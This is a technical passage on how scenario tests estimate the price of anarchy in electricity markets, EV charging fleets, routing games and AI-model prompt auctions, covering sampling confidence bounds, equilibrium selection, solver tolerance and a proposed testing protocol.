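The test by Chen, Shomalzadeh and colleagues uses the cost ranges, the fixed total of 100 kWh and the shrinking α described earlier. It leaves out power lines and voltages, and averages over ten draws for each market size.

The mean price of anarchy is close to one at every market size and far below the theoretical bound, as in the earlier rough calculation with these ranges. Raising δ and α together brings the market closer to the optimum.

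The paper also tests two other kinds of bid on the same draws. One is the rule $x_n = \beta_n\lambda$, in which participants bid the slope itself. The paper uses it when participants have no upper limit on what they can provide. With this rule, the Lerner index (the markup divided by the price) is on average 22% higher than with the paper's own rule (for δ = 0.6), while the price of anarchy is only 0.28% higher.

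The difference in markups comes mainly from the small markets. If every participant is at the middle of the ranges, the Lerner index under the rival rule is 1/(N − 1), and under their own rule it can be worked out from the price impact:

| Participants (N) | Lerner index, $x_n = \alpha\lambda + \beta_n$ | Lerner index, $x_n = \beta_n\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 14.8% | 25% |
| 10 | 8.7% | 11.1% |
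| 50 | 2.0% | 2.0% |

Costs differ only a little in the actual draws, so these higher markups waste very little.

When participants do have capacity limits $\hat{x}_n$, the comparison is with the bid $x_n = \hat{x}_n - \beta_n/\lambda$. Here the rival rule's Lerner index is 232% higher on average, more than three times as large, and its price of anarchy 0.31% higher. Under this bid, participant n's markup as a share of the price works out as

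$$\frac{x_n}{\sum_{m\ne n}(\hat{x}_m - x_m)}$$

The denominator of the markup is the other participants' spare capacity. If ten equal participants had a total capacity of 150 kWh, the markup would be 10/45, or 22% of the price, instead of 8.7%, and with less spare capacity it would be higher still. The test requires only that total capacity be at least 100 kWh, so the figure of 232% depends heavily on how much spare capacity the random draws contained. The deadweight loss, the gap in dollars between the equilibrium and the optimum, follows the same pattern as the markup.

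### Charging fleets that stay inefficient

Paccagnan and colleagues tested four fleets of electric vehicles, two of them drawn at random. They report the worst price of anarchy among 100 random fleets of each size. For each fleet they compute one equilibrium, because finding every equilibrium is hard in general. Their algorithm may fail to settle in small fleets, so they check that the point where it stopped is an equilibrium.

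In one of the random fleets, the price rises with the cube of demand. Each vehicle needs between 5 and 15 units of charge, has random arrival and departure times between 5 pm and 10 am, and has a limit on how quickly its charging rate can change. The worst ratio tends to one and the gap in cost tends to zero, as the theorem for pure-power prices requires.

The other three fleets face the prices from the example that reaches the 4/3 ceiling, which are constant in the evening and proportional to demand in the morning. One of these fleets is that example, with 9 units per vehicle and no other demand, and its ratio tends to about 1.33.

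Drawing the needs at random between 5 and 13 units barely changes the limit. These vehicles can charge at any time, so in a large fleet only the average need matters, and the more vehicles the test draws, the more reliably that average is close to 9. An average need of 9 happens to give the highest price-takers' ratio. The ratio would be 1.24 for an average of 8 and 1.29 for 10.

Adding demand from users who can't shift their consumption lowers the ratio. If these users take half a unit per vehicle in every morning hour, vehicles can't overload the morning as much before its price reaches the evening price, and the ratio in a large fleet falls from 1.33 to 1.2.

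### Splitting two wind farms into thirty

Some tests vary the number of participants without drawing new markets. *On the Equilibria and Efficiency of Electricity Markets with Renewable Power Producers* (Khazaei, Sun and Zhao, 2019) studies producers who must commit to an output a day ahead, before they know how much wind or sun there will be. They receive the day-ahead price for the output they commit. The next day, they receive the real-time price for any extra output or pay it for any shortfall.

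Their market is a standard test grid with 14 nodes and two renewable producers, who expect to generate 70 and 50 MWh. The forecast errors have a standard deviation of 15%. At the equilibrium the producers commit 77.3 and 46.1 MWh, so the first commits more than it expects to generate and the second less. The researchers then split each producer into equal parts, up to 30 producers in total, and recompute the equilibrium each time.

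As the number of owners grows, the expected cost of running the system falls toward the social optimum, the cost an operator could achieve by planning for every possible output in advance. The difference between day-ahead and real-time prices also shrinks. Demand, the conventional generators' costs and the renewable producers' sites stay the same throughout.

The researchers compute the equilibrium by guessing which power lines will be full, solving for the commitments, and checking whether the guess was right. For the real-time market, that depends on the weather. In 500 random draws of output, the guess held in 76% of cases for the original two producers, and in more than 65% even when the forecast errors were 25%. Each computed equilibrium is therefore an approximation, although the researchers consider it a close one.

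### What one participant gains by misreporting

A test can also measure the incentive to manipulate the market instead of the damage manipulation does. In *Restoring Incentive Compatibility in Two-Stage Energy Markets with Prosumers*, Koumpis, Kar and colleagues (2026) start from public data for three European countries, where buyers in the day-ahead market persistently report less demand than people later use. The shortfall is largest in the evening and overnight. The researchers attribute it to strategy, arguing that forecasting errors would not all go in one direction.

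They prove that an ordinary consumer's largest gain from understating its demand shrinks at the rate 1/√N as the day-ahead market grows. A prosumer here is a consumer who also owns a share of the generators that sell in the real-time market. When a prosumer understates its demand, the system needs more power the next day, and the prosumer's own generators help supply it at a higher price. Its gain stays above a positive amount that depends on its share of those generators and on their costs, but not on N.

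To illustrate this, they simulate a market in which the generators' supply is the same at every market size. One participant's true demand also stays the same, while the others' demands are drawn uniformly at random. For each market size, they average over many draws to estimate how much this participant can expect to gain by understating its demand. Because the participant is fixed, any change in its gain comes from the market around it. The result is an amount of money for one participant, like the gain from misstating demand in the theorem of Postlewaite and Roberts, so it can't be converted into a price of anarchy.

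The simulations also include a charge meant to discourage misreporting. The operator forecasts the next day's imbalance twice, with and without a participant's report, and charges the participant if the report makes the forecast worse. A higher charge reduces the gain from misreporting, but it also costs honest participants more if their demand is unusual.

### AI models that bid for prompts

*Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets* (Trivedi, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Google, is the most recent of these tests. It studies a platform that auctions each user's prompt to competing AI models. A model's value for a prompt is the reward it expects for its answer, minus the cost of producing it. The highest bidder wins and pays its own bid. Bidders therefore bid less than their values, and if the model with the highest value lowers its bid too much,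 the prompt goes to one with a lower value.

This auction achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or 63%, of the best possible welfare at any equilibrium and for any number of bidders. If the bidders' values are independent, the guarantee rises to 1 − 1/e², or 86.5%. If the values also come from the same distribution, the auction is fully efficient at every N. The losses therefore come from differences between the bidders, which can exist in a market of any size.

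Trivedi and colleagues simulated such auctions with strategic bidders, using EmbedLLM, a dataset for deciding which language model should answer which prompt. The losses were often much smaller than 37%, and efficiency was high even at equilibria chosen to be unfavourable. They attribute this to several models usually doing almost equally well, partly because developers often train cheaper models to imitate the best ones.

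A market has a competitive floor if, with probability at least 1 − ε, at least m of the models bidding on a prompt value it at f times the expected highest value or more. For example, if f = 0.9, m = 4 and ε = 0.1, then on at least nine prompts out of ten, four or more models value the prompt at 90% or more of the expected highest value.

The simplest case has two bidders who always clear the floor. Let the expected best value be 1 dollar, so that the floor is f dollars. The winning bid then can't be below f, because one of the two could raise its bid slightly and win more often at a profit. Now suppose that a bidder with value v switches to a random bid b between f and f + (1 − 1/e)(v − f), drawn with density 1/(v − b). A winning bid of b earns v − b, so the density and the profit cancel, and each dollar of the range above the current winning bid p adds one dollar to the expected gain. The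 bidder expects at least

$$f + \left(1-\tfrac1e\right)(v-f) - p$$

At an equilibrium nobody gains by switching, so on average the bidder with the highest value already earns at least this much. (Bidders don't know who has the highest value, but the random bid depends only on a bidder's own value and never loses money.) Adding the seller's revenue, which is p, gives the guarantee:

$$\text{efficiency} \ge f + \left(1-\tfrac1e\right)(1-f) = 1 - \frac{1-f}{e}$$

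With f = 0.5 this is 82%, and it reaches 100% when f is 1.

In practice some prompts have only one suitable model. When a bidder knows that this can happen, it bids less, and the winning bid may fall below the floor. The general theorem subtracts a penalty for this:

$$\text{efficiency} \ge 1-\frac1e + f\left[\frac1e - S_m(\epsilon)\right]_+$$

The subscript + means that a negative value inside the brackets is replaced by zero. The penalty $S_m(\epsilon)$ is the m-th root of the probability that at least m − 1 of m independent events happen, each with probability ε. For two bidders it is $\sqrt{2\epsilon - \epsilon^2}$. The table gives the guarantee for f = 0.9.

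| Bidders who clear the floor (m) | Floor never fails | Fails 1% of the time | Fails 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 96% | 84% | 63% |
| 4 | 96% | 92% | 74% |
| 16 | 96% | 95% | 84% |

With two close competitors, the theorem guarantees more than 63% only if the floor fails on fewer than about 7% of prompts. With more close competitors, the guarantee is useful even when the floor fails more often.

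The total number of bidders does not appear in the formula. If a hundred weak models join the auction, f, m and ε stay the same, and so does the guarantee. A strong newcomer can even lower it. Suppose that two models are each worth 6 cents on every prompt, so that f is 1 and the guarantee is 100%. If a third model joins that is always worth 12 cents, the other two reach only half of the best value, and the guarantee falls to 82%. A second model worth 12 cents would restore it to 100%. (These are guarantees, and actual efficiency may be higher throughout.)

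Differences in difficulty between prompts can hide a floor. Suppose the best model is worth 10 cents on an easy prompt and 2 cents on a hard one, and the two kinds are equally common. The average best value is 6 cents, so no model reaches even half of it on hard prompts, even if all the models are equally good. If bidders can see the prompt, the floor can be set separately for each kind, which gives a guarantee at least as strong as the one for all prompts together. Models' values also tend to rise and fall together because some prompts are harder than others. If the values are nearly independent once the prompt is known, the 86.5% guarantee still holds approximately.

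A platform can also create a floor by entering its own model in the auction. The other bidders then have to beat that model, which works like a reserve price.

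## What can a scenario test establish, and what can it not?

The tests on energy markets drew between 5 and 100 random markets at each size, and most of the ratios were close to one. Such tests cannot prove a claim about all markets, however many markets they draw, though a single counterexample would disprove it.

### One market can refute a bound

One market with a price of anarchy of 1.6 disproves the claim that the price of anarchy is at most 1.5 for every market in its class, however the researcher found that market. The only possible error is in the arithmetic, since a solver that rounds might produce 1.5001 where the true value is 1.5.

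*The Fixed Server Locality Gap of Count Load Assignment Games* (2026) avoids this problem by using exact fractions. The test covers 2,800 small games in which four clients each choose where to run a job. Each game has at most 320 possible outcomes, so the program can check them all and find every equilibrium in which nobody randomises. In 295 games, at least one equilibrium cost more than the optimum. The largest ratio was 856/487, or about 1.758, so any smaller upper bound for this class is false. According to the paper, this figure is not an estimate of the highest possible ratio.

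A test can also show that a bound is far above the ratios in ordinary markets, but this doesn't mean a tighter bound can be proved. If four participants use the bids of Johari and Tsitsiklis, random draws of ordinary costs would mostly give ratios barely above one. The bound of 1.5 still can't be lowered by much, because a market with carefully chosen costs reaches 1.49.

Random draws rarely come near such markets, because the markets' parameters have to fit together precisely. Piliouras and colleagues examine the standard examples in which congestion games with affine delays reach their worst ratio of 5/2. In these examples, participants are exactly indifferent between a good option and a bad one. When costs are drawn from a continuous distribution, an exact tie has probability zero.

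### How much K draws can guarantee

Suppose a researcher draws K markets independently from a fixed distribution, and the ratio is at most t in all of them. Let p be the share of the distribution with a ratio above t. The chance that all K draws miss this share is $(1-p)^K$. If p were larger than $1 - 0.05^{1/K}$, that chance would be below 5%. So with 95% confidence,

$$p \le 1 - 0.05^{1/K}$$

| Draws (K) | Largest share of markets that could be worse than t |
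|---|---|
| 5 | 45.1% |
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 100 | 2.95% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% |

For large K the limit is about 3/K. The limit also holds if t is the largest ratio drawn, which is not known in advance. To see why, let q be the value that a share p of the distribution exceeds. The largest draw is below q only if every draw is below q, which again has probability $(1-p)^K$.

Chen, Zhao and colleagues tested five draws at each size, so up to 45% of markets could be less efficient than the worst of the five. With the 100 random charging fleets per size, the limit is 2.95%. If one of the 100 draws exceeds t, the limit rises to 4.7%.

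The 95% confidence applies to each market size separately. In a test with 20 sizes, one of the 20 limits can easily be wrong. Replacing 0.05 with 0.05/20 gives 95% confidence that all 20 limits hold, and the limit for 100 draws per size becomes 5.8%.

The guarantee limits the share of markets whose ratio exceeds t, but not how far above t those ratios can be. Suppose 98% of markets have a ratio of 1.01 and the other 2% have a ratio of 10. The average ratio is about 1.19, but a test that draws 100 markets has a 13% chance of including none with a ratio of 10, in which case the researchers would report 1.01.

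A theorem can limit how high the ratio goes in untested markets, even if its bound is loose. With the bids of Johari and Tsitsiklis, the ratio for ten participants never exceeds 1.125. If 100 markets drawn at random from a distribution all have ratios below 1.01, then with 95% confidence at most 2.95% of the distribution has ratios between 1.01 and 1.125, and the average ratio is at most 1.01 + 0.0295 × 0.115, or about 1.013.

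Chen, Shomalzadeh and colleagues report the mean of ten draws for the utility's market, which gives a weaker guarantee than the largest draw would. A mean of 1.005 could come from ten markets at 1.005, or from nine at 1 and one at 1.05. Since no ratio is below one, the largest can't exceed 1.05, and we can conclude only that at most 25.9% of markets have a ratio above 1.05. If they had also reported a largest draw of, say, 1.006, the same bound would apply to ratios above 1.006.

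### What the scenario approach certifies

The guarantee for the largest draw is the simplest case of the scenario approach, a method for making decisions using samples from an unknown distribution. *The scenario approach meets uncertain variational inequalities and game theory* (Paccagnan and Campi, 2019) extends it to games. Participants choose plans that must work for each of K past observations, and the theorem gives an upper bound on the probability that a plan fails for a new observation. The bound depends on K and on the number of observations whose removal would change the plan, which is one for the largest draw.

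In their example, 100 electricity buyers schedule their consumption a day ahead. The price in each hour also depends on other users' demand, which the buyers know for the past 500 days. Each buyer minimises its bill on the worst of those days. In one run, the equilibrium depended on 7 of the 500 days. The theorem gave at most a 6.49% chance, with 99.9999% confidence, that a buyer's bill would exceed the worst one it had planned for. The researchers had generated the days from a known distribution, so they could calculate the true risk, which was between 0.11% and 0.16%.

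If the threshold had been fixed before anyone saw the data, 500 draws at the same confidence would give 2.7%. The higher figure is needed because the buyers chose their plans using the same 500 days.

This theorem requires a unique equilibrium. Pantazis, Fele and Margellos (2020), in *A posteriori probabilistic feasibility guarantees for Nash equilibria in uncertain multi-agent games*, cover every equilibrium at once when the limits on participants' choices are uncertain, such as the charge that a vehicle will need. The K observed limits leave a region with flat sides, and every equilibrium lies inside it. With confidence 1 − β, no point in the region has more than an ε(k) chance of violating a new limit, where k is the number of sides and

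$$\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\binom{K}{k}\bigl(1-\varepsilon(k)\bigr)^{K-k} = \beta$$

If the sum had only its k = 0 term, ε would be $1-\beta^{1/K}$, the formula for simple draws. But the sum has K terms, so β must be divided among them. With equal shares, β = 5% and K = 500 observations, ε is 8.6% for a region with seven sides, compared with 0.6% from the simple formula.

These results certify that a plan will remain feasible, or that a bill won't exceed a forecast, but none of them compares an equilibrium with the social optimum. A fleet with a price of anarchy of 4/3 could meet either standard. To certify efficiency, a researcher has to compute the ratio in each draw and apply the sampling guarantee to those ratios.

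### Typical markets can improve while the worst case deteriorates

When users share a link in proportion to their bids, worst-case efficiency falls from 82.8% with two users toward 75% as more join. Random markets of the same kind can become more efficient as the number of users grows.

Johari and Tsitsiklis do not give the following calculation. Suppose user n values a share d of the link at $a_n d$ dollars, and $a_n$ is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. The equilibrium condition $a_n(1-d_n) = \lambda$ gives every user with $a_n$ above λ a share of $1 - \lambda/a_n$, and the others get nothing. With many users, several of the $a_n$ are close to 1, and competition pushes λ close to 1 too.

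Write $\lambda = 1 - s$ and $a_n = 1 - u_n$. A user with $u_n$ below s then gets a share of about $s - u_n$. About N du users fall in any small interval of width du, and the shares add up to one:

$$N\int_0^s (s-u)\,du = \frac{Ns^2}{2} = 1, \qquad \text{so} \qquad s = \sqrt{\frac{2}{N}}$$

The best possible total is about 1 dollar. Capacity that goes to a user with $a_n = 1 - u$ loses u dollars per unit, so the total loss is

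$$N\int_0^s u(s-u)\,du = \frac{Ns^3}{6} = \frac{s}{3}, \qquad \text{and} \qquad \text{efficiency} \approx 1 - \frac{1}{3}\sqrt{\frac{2}{N}}$$

The table compares this approximation with the exact equilibrium when the $a_n$ are evenly spaced between 0 and 1, as they roughly are in a typical draw.

| Users (N) | Evenly spaced values | Approximation | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 89.5% | 85.1% | 76.3% |
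| 100 | 95.8% | 95.3% | 75.1% |
| 1,000 | 98.6% | 98.5% | 75.0% |

With 100 users, about 14 share the link, and they all value it almost equally. The worst case occurs only when one user values the link about twice as much as anyone else does. With these draws, the chance that every other user's value is below 60% of the highest is $0.6^{N-1}$, which is 1% for ten users and about one in $10^{22}$ for a hundred.

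A different distribution reverses the trend. If one user always has $a_n = 1$ and the others have random values between 0 and 0.5, average efficiency is 87% with one rival and falls toward 75% as more rivals join. Two researchers could run these two tests correctly and reach opposite conclusions about how market size affects efficiency.

### The limit lies outside the range of any test

A ratio of 1.0015 in the largest market drawn is compatible with a limit of either 1 or 1.001. On a graph whose axis runs from 1 to 1.1, both would look like convergence to one. The charging fleet with cold batteries and a price of 1 + z would look the same, although its limit is about 1.004.

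It helps to plot the excess over one against N on logarithmic axes, where an excess that falls as 1/N gives a straight line with slope −1 and one that falls as 1/N² gives slope −2. If the limit is above one, the curve eventually flattens. But it also flattens when the excess reaches the solver's rounding error, and slow convergence can look like a limit above one. For some road networks with fourth-power delays, the proven rate is $T^{-1/8}$, where $T$ is the traffic, and at that rate halving the excess takes 256 times as much traffic. In some networks the price of anarchy never settles. On the three roads whose delays contain sines and cosines, it completes a cycle only when traffic has grown about 535-fold, so a test over a hundredfold range would cover only part of the cycle.

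The trend also depends on what the researcher holds fixed as N changes, such as the total requirement or the price sensitivity in the utility's market.

### Which equilibrium the solver finds

The price of anarchy is defined by the worst equilibrium, but most solvers return only one equilibrium. This doesn't matter in markets with a unique equilibrium, such as the utility's market without shared limits. In markets with several, which one the solver returns depends on where it starts.

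Piliouras and colleagues give an example with two participants, who each choose A or B. Both always pay the same cost:

| | Participant 2 chooses A | Participant 2 chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| Participant 1 chooses A | 3 | 2 |
| Participant 1 chooses B | 1 | 3 |

If participant 1 chooses B and participant 2 chooses A, each pays 1, and neither gains by switching. If they swap choices, each pays 2, and this is also an equilibrium. The price of anarchy is therefore 2.

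Now suppose that each participant starts with a random probability of choosing A and gradually shifts toward the option that is cheaper given the other's current behaviour, a process modelled by replicator dynamics. The share of starting points that lead to the cheap equilibrium is $(9 + 2\sqrt3\,\pi)/27$, or about 73.6%. The other 26.4% lead to the expensive one, so the average ratio is 0.736 × 1 + 0.264 × 2, or about 1.26.

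*Average Case Performance of Replicator Dynamics in Potential Games* (Panageas and Piliouras, 2014) introduced the average price of anarchy, which weights each equilibrium by the share of starting points that lead to it. It always lies between the price of stability and the price of anarchy. A researcher who runs a solver of this kind once from a random start in each of many markets, then averages the results, estimates something close to it.

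More starts bring the estimate closer to the price of anarchy, and the sampling formula applies to them too. In the example, ten independent starts have a 95% probability of finding the expensive equilibrium. If that equilibrium cost 100 times as much as the cheap one instead of twice as much, at most one start in 101 would lead to it, and the researcher would need at least 300 starts for the same probability. The average ratio would still be below 2, although the price of anarchy would be 100.

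The gap between the price of anarchy and the average price of anarchy can also widen as N grows. Suppose N participants each place a task on one of N machines, and the cost is the number of tasks on the busiest machine. Everybody picking a machine at random is an equilibrium, and its expected cost grows roughly as log N/log log N. But replicator dynamics leads from almost every starting point to one task per machine, which is optimal. The price of anarchy therefore grows without limit, while the average price of anarchy is one at every N.

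Like the ordinary ratio, the average is unreliable when the optimal cost is close to zero. Subtracting 0.99 from every cost in the two-participant example would raise the average from 1.26 to about 27.

### Some equilibria are hard to compute

Scenario tests rely on a fast solver, and some markets with simple costs don't allow one. In network Cournot competition, each firm chooses how much to sell in each of several markets and may face different rivals in each. *Sharp Complexity Thresholds for Network Cournot Competition* (Hajiaghayi and Mahdavi, 2026) studies firms with convex quadratic costs that can depend on how a firm divides its output among markets. The price in each market falls along a concave polynomial curve as sales rise.

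If the demand polynomial has degree three or less, an algorithm can find an equilibrium to high precision in polynomial time. Finding one becomes PPAD-hard at degree four with four firms in a market, at degree five with three, and at degree six with two. A fast algorithm for these cases would also give a fast algorithm for every other problem in PPAD, including finding a Nash equilibrium of a general game. Even finding a rough approximation is hard in these cases. If each firm's cost depends only on its total output, however, an algorithm can find an equilibrium in polynomial time for demand of any degree.

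These hardness results concern worst-case markets, so random ones may well be easy to solve, but a solver may still fail on some draws. If researchers discard those draws, the remaining markets no longer follow the stated distribution, and the discarded ones may be the least efficient. Counting each failure as a ratio above t keeps the sampling guarantee valid.

Approximate equilibria cause another problem in large markets. A solver usually stops when no participant can gain more than some small amount by changing its bid. In the utility's market with ten participants of each kind and a requirement of 120 MWh, no participant can gain more than about 10 cents by moving away from the price-taking bids. A solver with a tolerance of 11 cents would accept the social optimum as an equilibrium and give a ratio of exactly one, while the true ratio is about 1.0002. This error is as large as the whole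 effect that the test should measure. A fixed tolerance hides more of the effect as N grows.

### Participants who don't play the equilibrium

Pantazis, Fele and Margellos (2023) argue in *A priori data-driven robustness guarantees on strategic deviations from generalised Nash equilibria* that strict rationality is an unrealistic assumption, because people have biases, habits and limited time to calculate. They certify a region around the equilibrium, whose size the user chooses, so that the guarantee still holds when players deviate moderately. Like the other scenario results, this guarantee concerns whether choices remain feasible.

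A rough calculation shows that deviations from equilibrium can waste more than strategic behaviour does. In the market with two types of participant, where half have the cost ½x² and half x², suppose everyone misses their equilibrium quantity by a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1 units, a tenth of the average quantity. In a large market, the errors waste about 0.015 dollars per pair of participants, or 1.1% of the optimal cost. Strategic behaviour wastes only 0.06% with ten participants, and that waste vanishes as N grows, while the waste from errors does not.

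Learning can take participants much further from the equilibrium. Piliouras and colleagues study a crowd of N drivers who repeatedly choose between two identical roads, where the delay on each equals its traffic. The even split is the equilibrium and the optimum. After each round, drivers shift toward the road that was faster, by an amount that depends on the difference in delay and a fixed learning rate. A larger crowd produces larger differences in delay, so the drivers shift more. With a learning rate of 1%, the even split becomes unstable once there are about 400 drivers, and most of the traffic then jumps from one road to the other and back. As N grows, the drivers' average delay approaches twice the optimum, or $2^p$ times the optimum if the delay on each road is the p-th power of its traffic.

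A researcher who computes only equilibria would find a ratio of one in this game at every size. Another routing game, in *The route to chaos in routing games* (2019), has a price of anarchy of 1 + 1/N, so a graph of its equilibria would look like a clear case of convergence to one. The paper uses the second game to discuss when the price of anarchy understates the inefficiency that arises as participants learn.

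### Theorems about random markets

Some theorems about random markets cover sizes that no test can reach. Deori, Margellos and Prandini (2016), in *Price of anarchy in electric vehicle charging control games*, study N vehicles that each need a random amount of charge. The price in period t is $p_t$ times total demand. If the needs are independent draws from one distribution with a finite mean and variance, the price of anarchy tends to one with probability one as N grows.

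The proof is a version of the three-step argument for the utility's market. The equilibrium minimises the total bill plus a penalty on the squares of the individual charging rates. With h periods and $g_n$ for the need of vehicle n, this gives

$$\text{PoA} - 1 \le \frac{p_{\max}}{p_{\min}}\cdot\frac{h\sum_n g_n^2}{\left(\sum_n g_n\right)^2}$$

The numerator grows in proportion to N and the denominator in proportion to N², so the right-hand side shrinks as 1/N. If needs always lie between two fixed positive limits, the ratio tends to one for every possible sequence of vehicles, without any assumption about probability. The random version also allows needs arbitrarily close to zero.

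The scenario test used 100 fleets at each size, with 12 periods, price coefficients from 0.1 to 10 and needs between 0 and 12. The excess cost fell toward zero as fleets grew, though not always steadily. With these numbers the theorem's bound is about 1 + 1600/N, where N is the number of vehicles, so it guarantees an excess cost below 5% only for fleets of more than about 32,000 vehicles. The test gives evidence about fleets of ordinary size, but the proof that the excess cost vanishes in the limit comes from the theorem.

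They also prove that if needs and charging limits come from a finite list of possible values, the lowest possible bill divided by N² tends to a fixed number as N grows. Differences between individual vehicles average out, so all large fleets from the same distribution are nearly the same market. A scenario test with a hundred draws of a thousand vehicles therefore covers little more than a single market. The sampling guarantee still holds, but for a distribution with hardly any variety. To test different markets, a researcher also has to vary what the participants share, such as the price curve or the average need.

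Lacker and Ramanan, in *Rare Nash Equilibria and the Price of Anarchy in Large Static Games*, calculate how quickly unusual markets become rare as the number of participants grows. Each participant has a random type, such as a driver's origin and destination, and is affected by the others only through the overall distribution of types and choices. As the number of participants grows, the price of anarchy eventually stays below any number greater than its value in the continuous game, where no single participant affects the outcome. That value can be above one. The result covers the worst equilibrium, so it does not depend on which equilibrium a solver finds.

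The probability of a ratio of at least r falls roughly as $e^{-cN}$ or faster. The constant c measures how far the mix of types must deviate from its expected composition to produce such a ratio.

For example, suppose each of N people travels with probability one half, and travellers choose between a road whose delay is the travelling share of the population that uses it and a road with a fixed delay of 1. If a share T of the people travel, they all take the first road, and for T between ½ and 1 the price of anarchy is about T²/(T − ¼). It reaches 1.05 only if at least 64% of the people travel. The formula for c in this case is

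$$c = T\ln(2T) + (1-T)\ln\bigl(2(1-T)\bigr) \approx 0.0395$$

The probability is therefore at most 2% with 100 people and less than one in $10^{17}$ with 1,000.

For congestion games with linear delays, the worst ratio is 5/2 when there are few participants and 4/3 in the continuous game. Lacker and Ramanan prove that, for any fixed set of such delays, the probability of a ratio clearly above 4/3 eventually falls faster than any exponential as the number of participants grows. Their results exclude many auctions, because a slightly higher bid can win the auction and make the bidder's payoff jump.

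### A protocol for an informative test

For a market like the utility's, a test could proceed as follows.

1. State the claim before drawing anything, for example that at most 5% of markets have a price of anarchy above 1.01 at each of the sizes N = 4, 16, 64, 256 and 1,024. Supporting this at all five sizes together, with 95% confidence, takes 90 independent draws per size with no ratio above 1.01.
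2. For each market, draw the shared parameters as well as the individual ones, and publish the ranges.
3. Repeat the test under different growth rules, with a requirement that grows with N and one that doesn't, and with a fixed and a shrinking price sensitivity.
4. If there may be several equilibria, start the solver from 59 random points in each market and keep the worst result. This finds any equilibrium that attracts at least 5% of starting points, with a probability of 95%.
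5. Set the solver's tolerance well below what a participant could gain by moving away from the optimum, and count every failed run as a ratio above 1.01.
6. Publish every ratio, along with the gap in dollars per participant.
7. Run the same procedure on a market whose limit is slightly above one, such as the charging fleet with cold batteries. If the results look the same as for a market that converges to one, the test can't support a claim about the limit.
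8. Separately, let an optimiser adjust the costs to make the ratio as high as possible. The highest ratio it finds is a lower bound on the worst case, which random draws would probably miss.
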